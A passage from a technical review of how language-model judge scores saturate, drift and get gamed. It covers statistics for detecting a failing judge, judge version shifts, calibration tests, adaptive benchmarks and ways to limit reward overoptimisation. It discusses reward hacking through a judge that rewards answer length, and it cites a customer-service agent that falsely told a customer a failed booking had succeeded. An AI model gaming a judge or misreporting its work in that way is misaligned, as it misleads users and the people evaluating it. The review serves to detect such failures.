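Headroom should be measured from the estimated ceiling, which may be lower than 5. To estimate the ceiling, the experts can look at the four answers that got a 4. If two of the questions are so confused that no answer could get full marks, the ceiling is 4.96 and the headroom is only 0.04. High marks can also be wrong, as SWE-bench Pro showed, so the experts should check a few answers with top marks too.

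The company can then compare the headroom with the smallest improvement it could reliably detect. For an 80% chance of detection at the two-sided 5% level, that is about 2.8 standard errors, or 0.20 points here. The headroom is at most 0.08 points, so even the largest possible improvement in the clarity score would be too small to detect reliably with this sample size. This rule is based on what the evaluation is for, so it doesn't need a universal cut-off.

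### The 15% rule from health questionnaires

Health researchers commonly count a ceiling effect as significant if more than 15% of people get the highest possible score. *Patient-reported outcome measures for hip preservation surgery*, a systematic review, takes this cut-off from quality criteria by Terwee and colleagues. According to *Self-Report Measures of Parental Self-Efficacy*, Terwee and colleagues drew on earlier criteria from the Medical Outcomes Trust.

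The cut-off is a convention, and some researchers use a different one. *Reliability and validity of the Arabic version of the Early Onset Scoliosis* questionnaire accepts up to 30% on each question, and several questions exceed that. In *Feasibility of 4 patient-reported outcome measures in a registry setting*, 45.8% of patients in a Danish hip-replacement registry had the top score on one general health index. The index may be too coarse, or many of the patients may have been well.

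The 15% rule transfers poorly to a judge's marks because it is much easier to get the top score on one five-point scale than on a long questionnaire. *Establishing anchor-based minimal important change values for the functional independence measure* applies the rule to a total score, where a patient reaches the maximum of 126 only with full marks on every item. In the fictional company, the share of top marks for both clarity and tone exceeded 15% at the first release, when neither had a serious problem. On a pass-or-fail test, the share of top scores is the pass rate.

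The loss at 15% is also small. In the normal model with a ceiling, a small improvement in every answer raises the average recorded score by only $\Phi(c)$ times that improvement, while the standard deviation shrinks as well. The number of answers needed to detect the improvement is therefore multiplied by

$$\frac{(\text{SD of }\min(X,c))^2}{\Phi(c)^2}.$$

With 16% of answers at the ceiling, the company needs 6% more answers than it would if the scores had no ceiling. With half at the ceiling it needs 36% more, with 84% 2.7 times as many, and with 95% about six times as many. A monitor could reasonably use 15% of answers at the ceiling as a trigger for checking the other statistics, but not as evidence that a dimension has stopped working.

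An alarm threshold built into software can be too high to detect a failing judge. *Qualixar OS* (Bhardwaj, 2026) describes a system for coordinating AI agents that raises an alarm when the Jensen–Shannon divergence between a judge's current and original score distributions exceeds 0.877. With base-2 logarithms, the divergence ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. On that scale, the company's clarity scores moved by only 0.20 between the first and third releases, and even a judge that went from using all five marks equally to giving every answer a 5 would move by only 0.61. With natural logarithms, the divergence can't exceed 0.69, so the alarm could never go off. Bhardwaj took the threshold from earlier work on agent behaviour and reports no test of whether it detects a failing judge.

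### A fixed set of tasks

An *anchor set* is a fixed sample of tasks with reference labels, which a team measures again at intervals. Jarmak proposes a protocol for using one to find out whether a score still tracks quality:

1. Sample tasks from each important category, and keep them out of the judge's prompt, examples and threshold tuning.
2. Choose the statistic, the sampling plan and the method for calculating uncertainty before looking at a new release.
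3. Record the judge's scores and independent expert marks for the first release.
4. For each later release, produce new answers to the same tasks in the same way, and have experts mark them by the same procedure.
5. Calculate a confidence interval for the change in the statistic, rather than just comparing two estimates.
6. Review separately whether the tasks still resemble current work. If they don't, end the old series and start a new one.

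Fixing the statistic in advance matters because an analyst who can choose among several correlations and subsets will usually find one that looks stable. The separate review can catch a judge that still works on old tasks but fails on new ones.

The training experiments by Gao and colleagues and by Laidlaw and colleagues give good reason to watch the relationship between the score and the target, not just the score, but they didn't test this protocol. Jarmak's closest example is a check on whether accepted code changes survive for 30 days. If the correlation between the evaluator's scores and survival falls below a threshold, the software marks the evaluator as broken and blocks publication of its results. The check has never run on live data, so nobody knows whether the threshold works. It would also leave out every change the evaluator rejected, because rejected code has no survival record.

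Sampling by category makes rare failures visible. In Jarmak's example, 1,000 outputs include 950 routine ones, 30 borderline ones and 20 clear defects. A random sample of 100 would contain about two defects, and missing one of them would change the estimated detection rate by 50 percentage points. Sampling 40 outputs from each category avoids this.

But the sampling plan also changes the correlation. Suppose a judge flags 80% of defects and 15% of acceptable outputs. In a sample with 40 defects and 80 acceptable outputs, its correlation with the expert labels is 0.64. In live traffic with 2% defects, its correlation is 0.25. A team that switched from the first sample to live traffic would see the correlation fall sharply, even though the judge's error rates hadn't changed. For pass-or-fail decisions, the miss rate and false-alarm rate are therefore better to monitor than the correlation.

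*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a similar check in production. Each week, at least three people label about 300 explanations, sampled according to whether the judge accepted, revised or dropped them and weighted towards newer items. The team compares the judge's agreement with the majority label to each person's, and adjusts the judge if it detects drift. Sampling this way keeps the check close to current work, but a change in agreement from one week to the next can come from the new items as well as the judge.

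The comparison with people also puts the judge at a disadvantage, because each person's vote helps decide the majority. Suppose three people and a judge each label 80% of yes-or-no items correctly, with independent errors. Each person agrees with the majority 84% of the time, but the judge does so only 74% of the time. Comparing each person with the other raters' labels would remove that advantage.

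### How many labels a correlation needs

*Fisher's transformation* makes it easy to calculate how many labels a team needs to detect a fall in a correlation. It replaces a correlation $r$ with

$$z=\tfrac12\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r},$$

which has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{n-3}$ whatever the correlation is, provided the data are roughly normal. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall from $r_1$ to $r_2$ at the two-sided 5% level, each of two independent samples needs

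$$n=2\left(\frac{1.96+0.84}{z_1-z_2}\right)^2+3$$

labelled items. Correlations of 0.70 and 0.50 become 0.867 and 0.549, so $n$ is about 158.

| Fall in correlation | Items needed in each sample |
|---|---|
| 0.70 to 0.60 | 521 |
| 0.70 to 0.50 | 158 |
| 0.70 to 0.40 | 83 |
| 0.70 to 0.30 | 53 |

The fictional company's accuracy correlation fell from 0.70 to 0.50 at the second release. With 50 answers per release, the chance of detecting a fall of that size is only 34%. For an 80% chance, the correlation would have to fall from 0.70 to about 0.28.

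A large first sample allows later checks to use smaller samples. If the company has 500 labelled answers from the first release, each later release needs about 95 instead of 158 to detect the same fall.

These sample sizes are for Pearson's coefficient. Spearman's needs a sample roughly 6% larger, and a five-point scale with many ties makes both calculations less accurate. Using the same tasks each time usually helps, because both samples then share some of the chance variation. A safer way to get the interval is to resample the tasks at random many times, keeping all the answers to a task together, and recalculate the change each time. This also works for within-prompt correlations, where the number of prompts matters more than the number of answers.

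### Repeated checks and false alarms

When nothing has changed, a single test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of giving a false alarm, and 52 independent tests over a year have a 93% chance of giving at least one. The chance is lower if the tests use overlapping data, but it can still be large. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) evaluates a common form of repeated testing, which checks the recent gap between a judge and human labels each time a new score arrives. It gave a false alarm in 75% of the data streams in which nothing had changed.

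If the team plans only a few checks, it can divide the 5% among them. With four checks a year at 1.25% each, detecting a fall from 0.70 to 0.50 takes about 224 items per sample instead of 158.

Li's method allows a check after every score. The current judge repeatedly re-scores answers whose text and human labels never change. Let $g$ be the gap between the judge's new score and the human label, rescaled so that 0.5 means no difference, and let $q_0$ be the average gap when monitoring began. To test whether the judge has become more lenient, the monitor starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and multiplies it after each score by

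$$1+\lambda(g-q_0).$$

The monitor must choose the bet $\lambda$ before it receives the new score, and $\lambda$ must be small enough that the stake can't become negative. If the judge hasn't changed, the multiplier averages 1, so the stake doesn't grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the stake ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is then at most $\alpha$, however often anyone checks it.

The company would need six such bets, because the judge's scoring could become more lenient or more severe on each of the three dimensions. To keep the overall chance of a false alarm at 5%, it would raise an alarm only when one stake reached 6/0.05, or 120. If the judge had no initial bias and then scored every answer exactly one point too high, $g$ would be 0.625. With the largest safe bet, $\lambda=2$, the stake would grow by 25% with each score and pass 120 after 22 scores. Real scores vary, so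 detection would usually take longer.

In Li's experiments, the method detected a change from one Gemini model to another in all 60 runs. A standard change detector with a controlled false-alarm rate detected the same change only 8% of the time. Li also combined the method with a monitor of the product's scores. If both raised an alarm within a set period, the diagnosis was that the judge had changed. This diagnosis was correct in 110 of 120 runs in which a stricter judge prompt had lowered the product's scores.

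The combined monitor can't replace new expert marks. The old answers can only reveal a change in the judge, and the product monitor detects only falling scores. If the assistant's answers got worse in a way that raised the judge's scores, neither part would trigger an alarm. The test on old answers also measures only the average gap, so it could miss a judge that had begun to rank the answers differently.

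### When the judge changes

*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) distinguishes three effects of replacing a judge. The *level* of the scores may change while the ranking of the outputs stays the same, the ranking may change, or the judge may lose *resolution* and give nearly every output the same score. The paper compares older and newer versions of three open-weight models as judges of machine-learning research proposals.

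| Judge | Shift in average score | Top 30% that changed | Pairs tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 standard deviations more lenient | 37% | 18% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 standard deviations more severe (could be chance) | 39% | 26% |
| Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 standard deviations more lenient | 59% | 86% |

The new Mistral judge gave 93% of the proposals the same score. It still wrote specific comments on each proposal, and when it only had to list defects, it listed more for flawed proposals than for sound ones, so the fault was in converting its assessment into a number. Rewording the prompt restored some of the spread in scores. The judge still separated good code from bad, so checking a judge on one kind of output can't show that it works on another.

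Zhang and Yang recommend running about 200 judge calls on a fixed set before relying on a new version of the judge. The team first checks whether the new version has lost resolution, then whether the ranking has changed more than it does between repeated runs of one version, and finally whether the level of the scores has shifted. If resolution is gone, the team shouldn't use the new judge for that task. If the ranking has changed, the team has to score the old outputs again, because no adjustment to the old scores can reproduce the new ranking. If only the level has shifted, the team can adjust the scores.

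The categories are less distinct in practice. Zhang and Yang describe the Qwen change as mainly a change in level, but 37% of the top 30% also changed. Some of that turnover is ordinary variation between runs, but correcting the level may not be enough for a team that uses the judge for selection. Zhang and Yang also settled on the thresholds after seeing much of the data, though the rule gave the expected diagnosis for two later pairs of judges.

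An anchor set made mainly of artificial errors could also exaggerate a change in the judge. On a smaller set, half of which consisted of deliberately clean or flawed proposals, the new Gemma judge was 0.30 standard deviations more severe, compared with only 0.11 on ordinary proposals.

Editing the judge's prompt can have an even larger effect. In *Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem*, Yuchen Zhu scored the same eight outputs with three versions of a judge prompt. The average total was 0 out of 10 with the first version, 8 with the second and 10 with the third. Eight outputs are too few to estimate a typical effect, but the outputs were identical each time, so they can't explain the difference. Zhu recommends keeping the judge's version fixed and never combining scores from different versions. If a provider may change a model without renaming it, the fixed version also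 needs regular checks on old answers.

### Testing whether a calibration still holds

A team can correct a judge's level by *calibration*, which means using expert-marked examples to convert its scores into predicted expert marks. The conversion may fail for a new system whose answers differ in style. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, propose a *transport test* for this. Let $S$ be the judge's score, $f(S)$ the predicted mark and $Y$ the actual reference label. The team labels a sample of the new system's answers and tests whether the average of

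$$Y-f(S)$$

is zero. The prediction can also take other features into account, such as the answer's length. If the average is clearly above or below zero, the team should fit a new conversion or stop reporting absolute scores for that system. Landesberg and Narayan recommend 50 to 200 labels per system or time period.

They fitted the conversion on answers from one Llama model, then tested it on four other systems. The conversion stayed accurate for the same model with a different random seed, for a larger model and for a changed prompt. It failed for a system that gave deliberately unhelpful answers, whose converted scores were too high by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. This failure is easy to detect, and the reference labels came from GPT-5, not people.

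The test can miss a smaller failure. Testing four systems at an overall 5% level means testing each at 1.25%. If individual errors have a standard deviation of 0.2, 50 labels give an 80% chance of detecting an average error of 0.09, and 200 labels give the same chance of detecting an average error of 0.05. When GPT-4o-mini judged its own code in another of their experiments, the average error was 0.065, which a test with 50 labels would miss more than half the time. A team should therefore report the interval, not just whether the system passed.

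Landesberg and Narayan also warn that an average error of zero can hide errors that cancel, such as when the judge overrates bad answers and underrates good ones. They suggest checking each tenth of the score range separately. In the extreme case, a judge that gave the same marks as before but in random order would still have an average error of zero, as long as the average quality of the answers hadn't changed. One set of expert marks is enough to check both the level of the scores, with the transport test, and their order, with the correlation.

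### A diagnostic order

Jarmak advises teams not to adjust the pass mark while they look for the cause of an alarm. Raising it would select even more strongly on a doubtful score, and lowering it would let more weak work through. Teams can still use the score for diagnosis, but they shouldn't use it to decide what to release.

The following order starts with faults that are easy to check and would spoil the later comparisons. The order is based on judgement, and a real alarm can have several causes.

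1. **Pipeline fault.** Confirm that the judge scored the right, complete answers and that each score sits beside the matching expert mark. A check that didn't run properly should count as missing, not as a failed answer. Jarmak cites a study of 1,960 Java projects in which developers rarely repeated an automated build on unchanged code, but about 68% of the repeated builds changed outcome.
2. **Changed judge or prompt.** Have the current judge score old answers again, and compare the results with its original scores.
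3. **Drift in human labels.** Mix old answers with new ones and have the experts mark them without knowing which are which.
4. **Ceiling or range restriction.** Calculate how far the correlation would have fallen just from the extra top scores and the narrower range of quality.
5. **Changed workload.** Compare the mix of tasks with the original mix, and look at each category separately. If the anchor tasks are the same as before, a change in live traffic can't have caused the alarm, but it may mean that the tasks are out of date.
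6. **Gaming.** Look for a feature that raises the judge's scores without raising the experts' marks, and test it by changing only that feature. Ruling out the other causes isn't enough to establish this one.

The fictional company can use this order to investigate accuracy at the third release. The correlation has fallen from 0.70 to 0.25, a drop of about three standard errors. The transport test gives a clearer alarm. If both sets of marks had a standard deviation of about 1 at the first release, a judge's mean of 4.2 should correspond to an expert mean of about 3.96, but the experts' mean is 3.3, which is more than four standard errors lower. Suppose the six checks then give these results.

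| Check | Result | What it explains |
|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | The judge had received two answers cut short, and scoring them in full raises the correlation to 0.27 | Almost nothing |
| Judge | On the first release's answers, the current judge averages 3.6 instead of 3.4, and its correlation with the original expert marks is 0.68 | About 0.2 of the 0.8-point rise in the judge's mean, but not the fall in correlation |
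| Experts | They now give the first release's answers 3.3 instead of 3.4, in almost the same order | The apparent fall in quality since the first release |
| Ceiling and range | The extra top marks, and a fall in the standard deviation of the experts' marks from 1.0 to 0.9, would lower the correlation from 0.70 to about 0.60 | A small part of the fall in correlation |
| Workload | The 50 questions are the same, but billing questions have grown from 20% to 45% of live traffic | Nothing in this alarm, though the company needs a new anchor set |
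| Gaming | The judge's marks are 1.4 points above the experts' on the 27 answers longer than 150 words, and 0.3 above on the other 23 | Possibly most of the rest |

Length may not be the cause, because longer answers may go with harder questions that the judge overrates for another reason. To test this, the company adds sentences with no new information to 20 short answers. The judge's average rises by 0.5 points, with a standard error of 0.13, while the experts' average stays the same. The company's records also show that it repeatedly kept whichever version of the assistant the judge scored higher, and that those versions wrote longer answers. Selecting on the judge's scores had unintentionally favoured length, while accuracy had stayed about the same since the first release.

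## Tests of the remedies

The fictional company's clarity questions no longer separate one release from the next, and its accuracy judge overrates long answers. Harder questions might fix the clarity problem, but they won't stop the judge from rewarding length. Correcting that bias calls for more expert marks or less optimisation of the judge's score.

### Harder and refreshed items

Harder questions can separate strong systems again, but they are expensive to write, and SWE-bench Pro showed that new items can have the same faults as the old ones.

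New items can also change what a test measures, even when the people collecting them try to prevent it. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) followed the original procedure to collect new test photographs for ImageNet, an image benchmark. Models were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new photographs, although their ranking hardly changed.

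The company should therefore have its old releases answer the new questions too. Suppose the fourth release averages 4.3 for clarity on the harder questions, and the third averaged 4.9 on the old ones. Those scores aren't comparable, but if the third release averages 4.1 on the harder questions, the fourth is 0.2 points better. This requires the company to keep old releases running and mark twice as many answers.

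### Adaptive testing

An adaptive test chooses each question according to how the system did on the previous ones. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, built one from six existing benchmarks. It works as follows:

1. Fit the two-parameter item response model to other models' results, which gives every question a difficulty and a discrimination.
2. Ask the new model one question and estimate its ability from the result.
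3. Ask the unused question with the most information at that ability, and update the estimate.
4. Repeat until the test reaches a set length, or until the standard error is small enough.

They tested the method on 61 to 94 checkpoints (versions saved during training) from each of six language models. To separate the two parts of the method, they also estimated ability from randomly chosen questions. *Rank distance* is the difference between a model's ranks on two benchmarks that test the same skill. *Fluctuation* is how much the score jumps between checkpoints, and *steadiness* is the rank correlation between the score and the amount of training.

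| Measure | Questions | Random, accuracy | Random, ability estimate | Adaptive, ability estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank distance (lower is better) | 10 | 20.0 | 14.1 | 10.1 |
| | 500 | 9.1 | 8.4 | 8.3 |
| Fluctuation (lower is better) | 10 | 29.0 | 18.2 | 10.7 |
| | 500 | 10.2 | 10.9 | 4.9 |
| Steadiness (higher is better) | 10 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.76 |
| | 500 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.88 |

With 500 questions, adaptive selection barely changes the rank distance but halves the fluctuation. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, one model's accuracy stayed level through the last 30% of training while its estimated ability kept rising. Hofmann and colleagues call this delaying saturation. Their evidence depends on the assumption that more training made the model better, which is reasonable for these runs but doesn't replace a reference label.

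An adaptive test can't get more information from a benchmark than the full set of questions provides, but it can get much of that information from fewer questions. Suppose a system passes 950 of 1,000 questions 99% of the time and the other 50 half the time, and all have a discrimination of 1. An adaptive test that selects those 50 gets 57% of the information from 5% of the questions. If all questions have the same discrimination, the number of correct answers already contains everything the results show about ability. An ability estimate can therefore improve on full-test accuracy only by giving less weight to questions that discriminate poorly.

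Many of those questions are faulty. In 100-question tests drawn from MMLU, random selection included an average of 0.75 mislabelled questions, while adaptive selection included 0.01. Making the test harder did not work as well as adaptive selection. With 1,848 questions each, a hard subset of MMLU had a rank distance of 14.5, compared with 8.3 for adaptive selection.

The main drawback is the need for calibration data. Hofmann and colleagues calibrated their questions with results from 102 other models, and a newly written question has no such results. Questions that none of those models solved all get the same maximum difficulty, so the method can't choose sensibly among them for a stronger model. Frontier models are the most likely to run into this limit, and the experiment used only much weaker ones.

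*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) applies the same selection rule to safety benchmarks. Skipping questions could also matter there because a model with a high estimated ability may still fail dangerously on one easy question that an adaptive test is unlikely to include.

### Linking old and new tests

A team that replaces a test usually loses its trend line. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, keep the trend by putting models and benchmarks on one scale. They assume that model $m$ scores

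$$\text{score}(m,b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

on benchmark $b$, where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha_b$ is its slope. This is item response theory with whole benchmarks in place of questions. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so they gave one easy benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

Suppose an old test has difficulty 0, a new one has difficulty 2, and both have a slope of 2. Models with capabilities of 1, 2 and 3 score 88%, 98.2% and 99.8% on the old test, and 12%, 50% and 88% on the new one. Models that take both tests link the two, but they need to take them before the old test saturates. A one-point error in a score of 98.2% changes the estimated capability by 0.2 to 0.4, while the same error in a score of 50% changes it by 0.02.

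Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, using only models with scores on at least four benchmarks. On the resulting scale, the best models' capability rose by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. To check the scale, they used it to predict the logarithm of METR's time horizons. It explained 85% of the variation, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data. Time horizons also come from automated tests, so this agreement doesn't show that the scale tracks useful work.

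The method assumes that one number can describe a model, but Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Adding more coding benchmarks would therefore raise their estimated capability even if the models stayed the same. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves also roughly doubles its weight. The basic formula lets every score approach 100%, so if flawed questions cap a benchmark at 84%, strong models will look weaker than they are, or the benchmark will look harder than it is.

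A long trend line is also an unreliable way to detect acceleration. Ho and colleagues simulated data in which progress never sped up, and their procedure still detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average. In the real data, it estimated that progress was 1.95 times as fast after April 2024, just short of their threshold of 2. They recommend treating such a result only as a reason to look further.

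### When every answer in a training group gets top marks

Saturation has a more immediate effect in training. GRPO, the method Sahoo and Shenk used, samples a group of answers to each prompt and gives answer $i$ the *advantage*

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\bar R}{s_R},$$

where $R_i$ is its reward and $\bar R$ and $s_R$ are the group's mean and standard deviation. Training makes an answer more likely in proportion to its advantage. If all the answers get a 5, every numerator is zero. (Software adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero.) The prompt then contributes nothing to the reward part of the update, however good or bad the answers are.

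With pass-or-fail rewards and eight independent answers, a prompt gives no signal when all eight pass or all eight fail.

| Chance that an answer passes | Groups with no signal | Prompts sampled per useful group |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% | 1.0 |
| 90% | 43% | 1.8 |
| 98% | 85% | 6.7 |
| 99% | 92% | 12.9 |

When a group's scores are almost tied near the ceiling, a trivial or random difference between them can affect training as much as a serious error. If seven answers get a 5 and the eighth gets a 1, their advantages are 0.38 and −2.65. If the eighth gets a 4.9 instead, the advantages are the same, because the standard deviation shrinks along with the difference.

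*DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) discards prompts whose answers are all right or all wrong and keeps sampling until the batch is full. A 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 42% to 50% when this step was added after the paper's other changes, so the result doesn't show how much the step would help alone. The extra sampling doesn't necessarily slow training much, since a few very long answers often take up most of the generation time.

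Eight correct answers to a mathematics problem deserve the same reward, but a language-model judge may give eight 5s to answers of different quality. Discarding the prompt then hides the judge's failure to distinguish them. The filter also keeps prompts on which the scores differ only because the judge is inconsistent.

Another option is to revise the rubric during training. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, had a language model compare answers from the current model with answers from a reference model and write new criteria based on the differences. Models trained this way did up to 8% better than models trained on fixed rubrics. Some of the tests used language-model judges, so part of that gain could reflect biases that the judges share with the model that wrote the criteria. The reward also can't be used to track progress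 when the rubric changes, which makes a fixed anchor set more important.

### Combining many judge scores with a few expert marks

A team that no longer trusts its judge may still get some use from it. *Prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in 2023, estimates an average from a few reference labels and many proxy scores. Suppose experts mark $n$ answers and the judge scores those and $N$ others. The estimate of the average expert mark is

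$$\hat\mu=\bar Y_n+\lambda\,(\bar X_N-\bar X_n),$$

where $\bar Y_n$ is the experts' average, $\bar X_n$ is the judge's average on the same answers, and $\bar X_N$ is its average on the others. If the judge is one point too generous everywhere, the error cancels in the brackets. The brackets only correct for the marked answers having been unusually easy or hard.

If $N$ is very large, $\bar X_N$ hardly varies, and the variance of the estimate is the variance of $Y-\lambda X$ divided by $n$. The best weight is $\lambda=r\,s_Y/s_X$, where $r$ is the correlation between judge and experts. The variance is then

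$$\frac{(1-r^2)\,s_Y^2}{n},$$

compared with $s_Y^2/n$ for the expert marks alone. In the best case, the judge's scores therefore make each expert mark worth $1/(1-r^2)$ marks.

| Release | Accuracy correlation | Gain | Marks that 50 are worth | Marks needed to keep the first release's precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.70 | 1.96 | 98 | 50 |
| Second | 0.50 | 1.33 | 67 | 74 |
| Third | 0.25 | 1.07 | 53 | 92 |

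Because the accuracy correlation fell, the company needs 42 more expert marks per release. A ceiling has a similar effect. In the normal model, a judge that gives top marks to 84% of answers has a correlation of 0.42 instead of 0.70, and the gain drops to 1.21.

These gains are upper limits. If the judge scores only ten times as many other answers as the experts mark, the gain at a correlation of 0.70 is 1.80. The gain also depends on the weight, which the original method set at $\lambda=1$. When the two sets of scores have the same spread, that weight gives no gain at a correlation of 0.50, and at 0.25 it requires 1.5 times as many expert marks as ignoring the judge would. A later version, *PPI++*, chooses the weight from the data.

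When two releases are compared on the same questions, the relevant correlation is between the judge's score differences and the experts' score differences. If that correlation is only 0.3, the gain is 1.10, even if the judge's scores track the experts' scores well within each release.

The method is valid however bad the judge is, but it needs a representative sample of expert marks. The company's 50 old questions no longer represent its traffic, so it would have to draw new ones at random or reweight the categories. A better estimate of the average also does not help the company choose between two drafts of an answer.

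### Judges that are no better than the system they grade

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that when a judge is no more accurate than the system it grades, no method of correcting its scores can reduce the number of reference labels needed by more than half.

The yes-or-no case shows why. Suppose a system answers correctly with probability $p$, and a judge is right no more often than the system. The most useful such judge (apart from one that is systematically wrong) errs only by rejecting correct answers. If the system is right 90% of the time, this judge passes 80% of the answers, all of them correct, and rejects the other 20%, half of which are also correct. Its squared correlation with the truth is 0.44, so the gain is 1.8. In general, the squared correlation is at most $(2p-1)/2p$, so the gain is at most $2p$ and never more than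 2.

The limit matters most for frontier models, because a company that has just trained the best model may have no better model to judge it. But checking an answer can be easier than producing it, so a judge that can run code or consult a reference solution may be more accurate than the model it judges. In that case, the limit doesn't apply.

Some methods try to save labels by assuming that they know how often the judge is wrong. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's true-positive and false-positive rates into the estimate, and can let them differ between groups of outputs. If a judge passes a share $m$ of answers, and it passes correct ones at rate $T$ and wrong ones at rate $F$, the true share of correct answers is

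$$p=\frac{m-F}{T-F}.$$

With $m=0.80$, $T=0.95$ and $F=0.30$, 77% of the answers are correct. If a new system writes more persuasive wrong answers and $F$ rises to 0.50 while $m$ stays at 0.80, only 67% are correct, but a team using the old $F$ would still report 77%. If the team knows only that $T$ is between 0.90 and 0.98 and $F$ between 0.20 and 0.40, the true share could be anywhere from 69% to 86%. The team could narrow that range by collecting reference labels, but not by collecting more judge scores.

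### Rubrics derived from known outcomes

Expert marks can also improve the judge. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) describes RubricForge, which rewrites a judge's rubric using cases with known outcomes. The judge first grades a few of these cases with a generic rubric. A language model then revises the rubric based on the judge's mistakes, without changing the judge's weights. After about 200 gradings, RubricForge keeps the rubric that agrees best with a separate validation set.

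They tested it on customer-service agents from τ-bench, where the final state of a database shows whether the agent did what the customer asked. Their main concern was *false passes*, in which the judge accepts a failed attempt. In one, the booking tool reported that the payment didn't add up, but the agent told the customer the booking had succeeded. The judge accepted this when using the generic rubric and rejected it when using the new one.

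| Result on 62 test cases | Generic rubric | RubricForge |
|---|---|---|
| False passes among 52 failures | 9 | 6 |
| Successes recognised out of 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Accuracy | 72.6% | 77.4% |
| AUC | 0.500 | 0.485 |

Quinn and colleagues write in the abstract that false passes became roughly half as common, but they fell from 9 to 6, which is a drop of a third. The difference is three cases, and all three would favour the same rubric a quarter of the time by chance. The AUC shows that the judge's scores did not rank successes above failures with either rubric. Rejecting every case would have given an accuracy of 83.9% and no false passes.

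On WebShop, a shopping benchmark with graded outcomes, the new rubric improved the rank correlation from 0.37 to 0.41 but made the scores less accurate on average. False passes among 47 failures fell only from 23 to 22. The experiment used one judge with 7 billion parameters. A stronger judge might benefit more from the new rubric, or might already detect the failed booking with a generic one.

Deriving the rubric for τ-bench took 111 labelled cases. Putting four labelled examples in the judge's prompt was simpler but raised the number of false passes to 17, so labels can also make a judge worse.

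### Stopping early and staying close to the start

If the proxy can't be repaired, a team can optimise it less. The simplest way is to have experts mark answers from several checkpoints and keep the best one. Gao and colleagues' formula for best-of-n suggests that this doesn't require much precision. If $d^*$ is the distance at which the gold reward peaks, the formula is equivalent to

$$R(d)=R(d^*)\left[1-\left(\frac{d}{d^*}-1\right)^2\right].$$

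Going 20% past the peak loses 4% of the gain, and going 50% past it loses 25%. Because the score changes so little near the peak, the peak is hard to find. In *Rubric Dropout*, the gold score fell by only about 3 points between its peak at step 240 and step 600. If the change in score on a single question has a standard deviation of 20 points, about 350 questions marked at both checkpoints are needed for an 80% chance of detecting that fall.

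A KL penalty limits how far training moves the model from the original without requiring labels at every checkpoint. Gao and colleagues found that it acted much like early stopping. At a given distance from the original model, it raised the proxy score but did not measurably improve the gold score, though they warned that this could depend on the training settings. The χ² penalty from Laidlaw and colleagues did better in most of their tests, but a developer would need reference labels to choose its strength and another training run for each strength tried.

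### Training against many plausible rewards

Liu and colleagues avoid relying on a single proxy. They consider every possible true reward that has correlation $r$ with the proxy under the base policy, and train for the best result under the worst of these. With all rewards standardised under the base policy, the training objective is

$$r\,\tilde G-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,(\chi^2-\tilde G^2)},$$

where $\tilde G$ is the gain in proxy reward and $\chi^2$ is the divergence from the base policy, as in Laidlaw and colleagues' bound. The lower the correlation, the more the policy loses by moving away from the base policy.

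They compared this method with the χ² penalty in the same five settings. Higher scores in the table are better, and the base policy would score 0 in every column. The worst case covers only states that the base policy visits, because the proxy's correlation places no limit on the reward anywhere else.

| Setting | χ² penalty, true reward | χ² penalty, worst case | Robust training, true reward | Robust training, worst case |
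|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 16.9 | −19,600 | 12.7 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −1.0 | −5,310,000 | 1.3 | −63 |
| Insulin | 6,000 | −27.5 | 6,300 | −1.7 |
| Chatbot | 8.3 | −1.8 | 5.4 | −0.1 |
| Tomatoes | 6.3 | −1.5 | 4.6 | −1.4 |

Robust training improved the worst case in every setting, but it lowered the true reward in three of the five, including the chatbot, whose true reward was again only a larger reward model. A developer who fears an unknown flaw in the proxy might accept that trade, but would give up some true reward even if the proxy turned out to be good.

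The worst-case figures also show that training failed to find the best policy. The base policy scores exactly 0 under every reward in the set, so a policy that maximised the worst case could never score below 0. All five did, so not training would have been safer by this measure. A test with a different assumed correlation is further evidence of this training failure. When the true correlation in the traffic setting was 0.9, a policy trained for 0.9 had a worst case of −9,330, while one trained for 0.3 had −22.

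Part of the improvement may come from longer training of the network that both methods use to estimate how far the policy has moved. When Liu and colleagues also trained this network for longer with the χ² penalty, that penalty's worst case in the insulin setting improved from −27.5 to −8.8.

They also tested a version that assumes the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and acceleration. It had a higher true reward than the general robust method in both settings where they ran it (16.5 for traffic and 3.7 for the pandemic). Its worst case was above 0 with the features in the proxy, but fell below 0 again when the true reward depended on features missing from the proxy.

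### Combined scores as new targets

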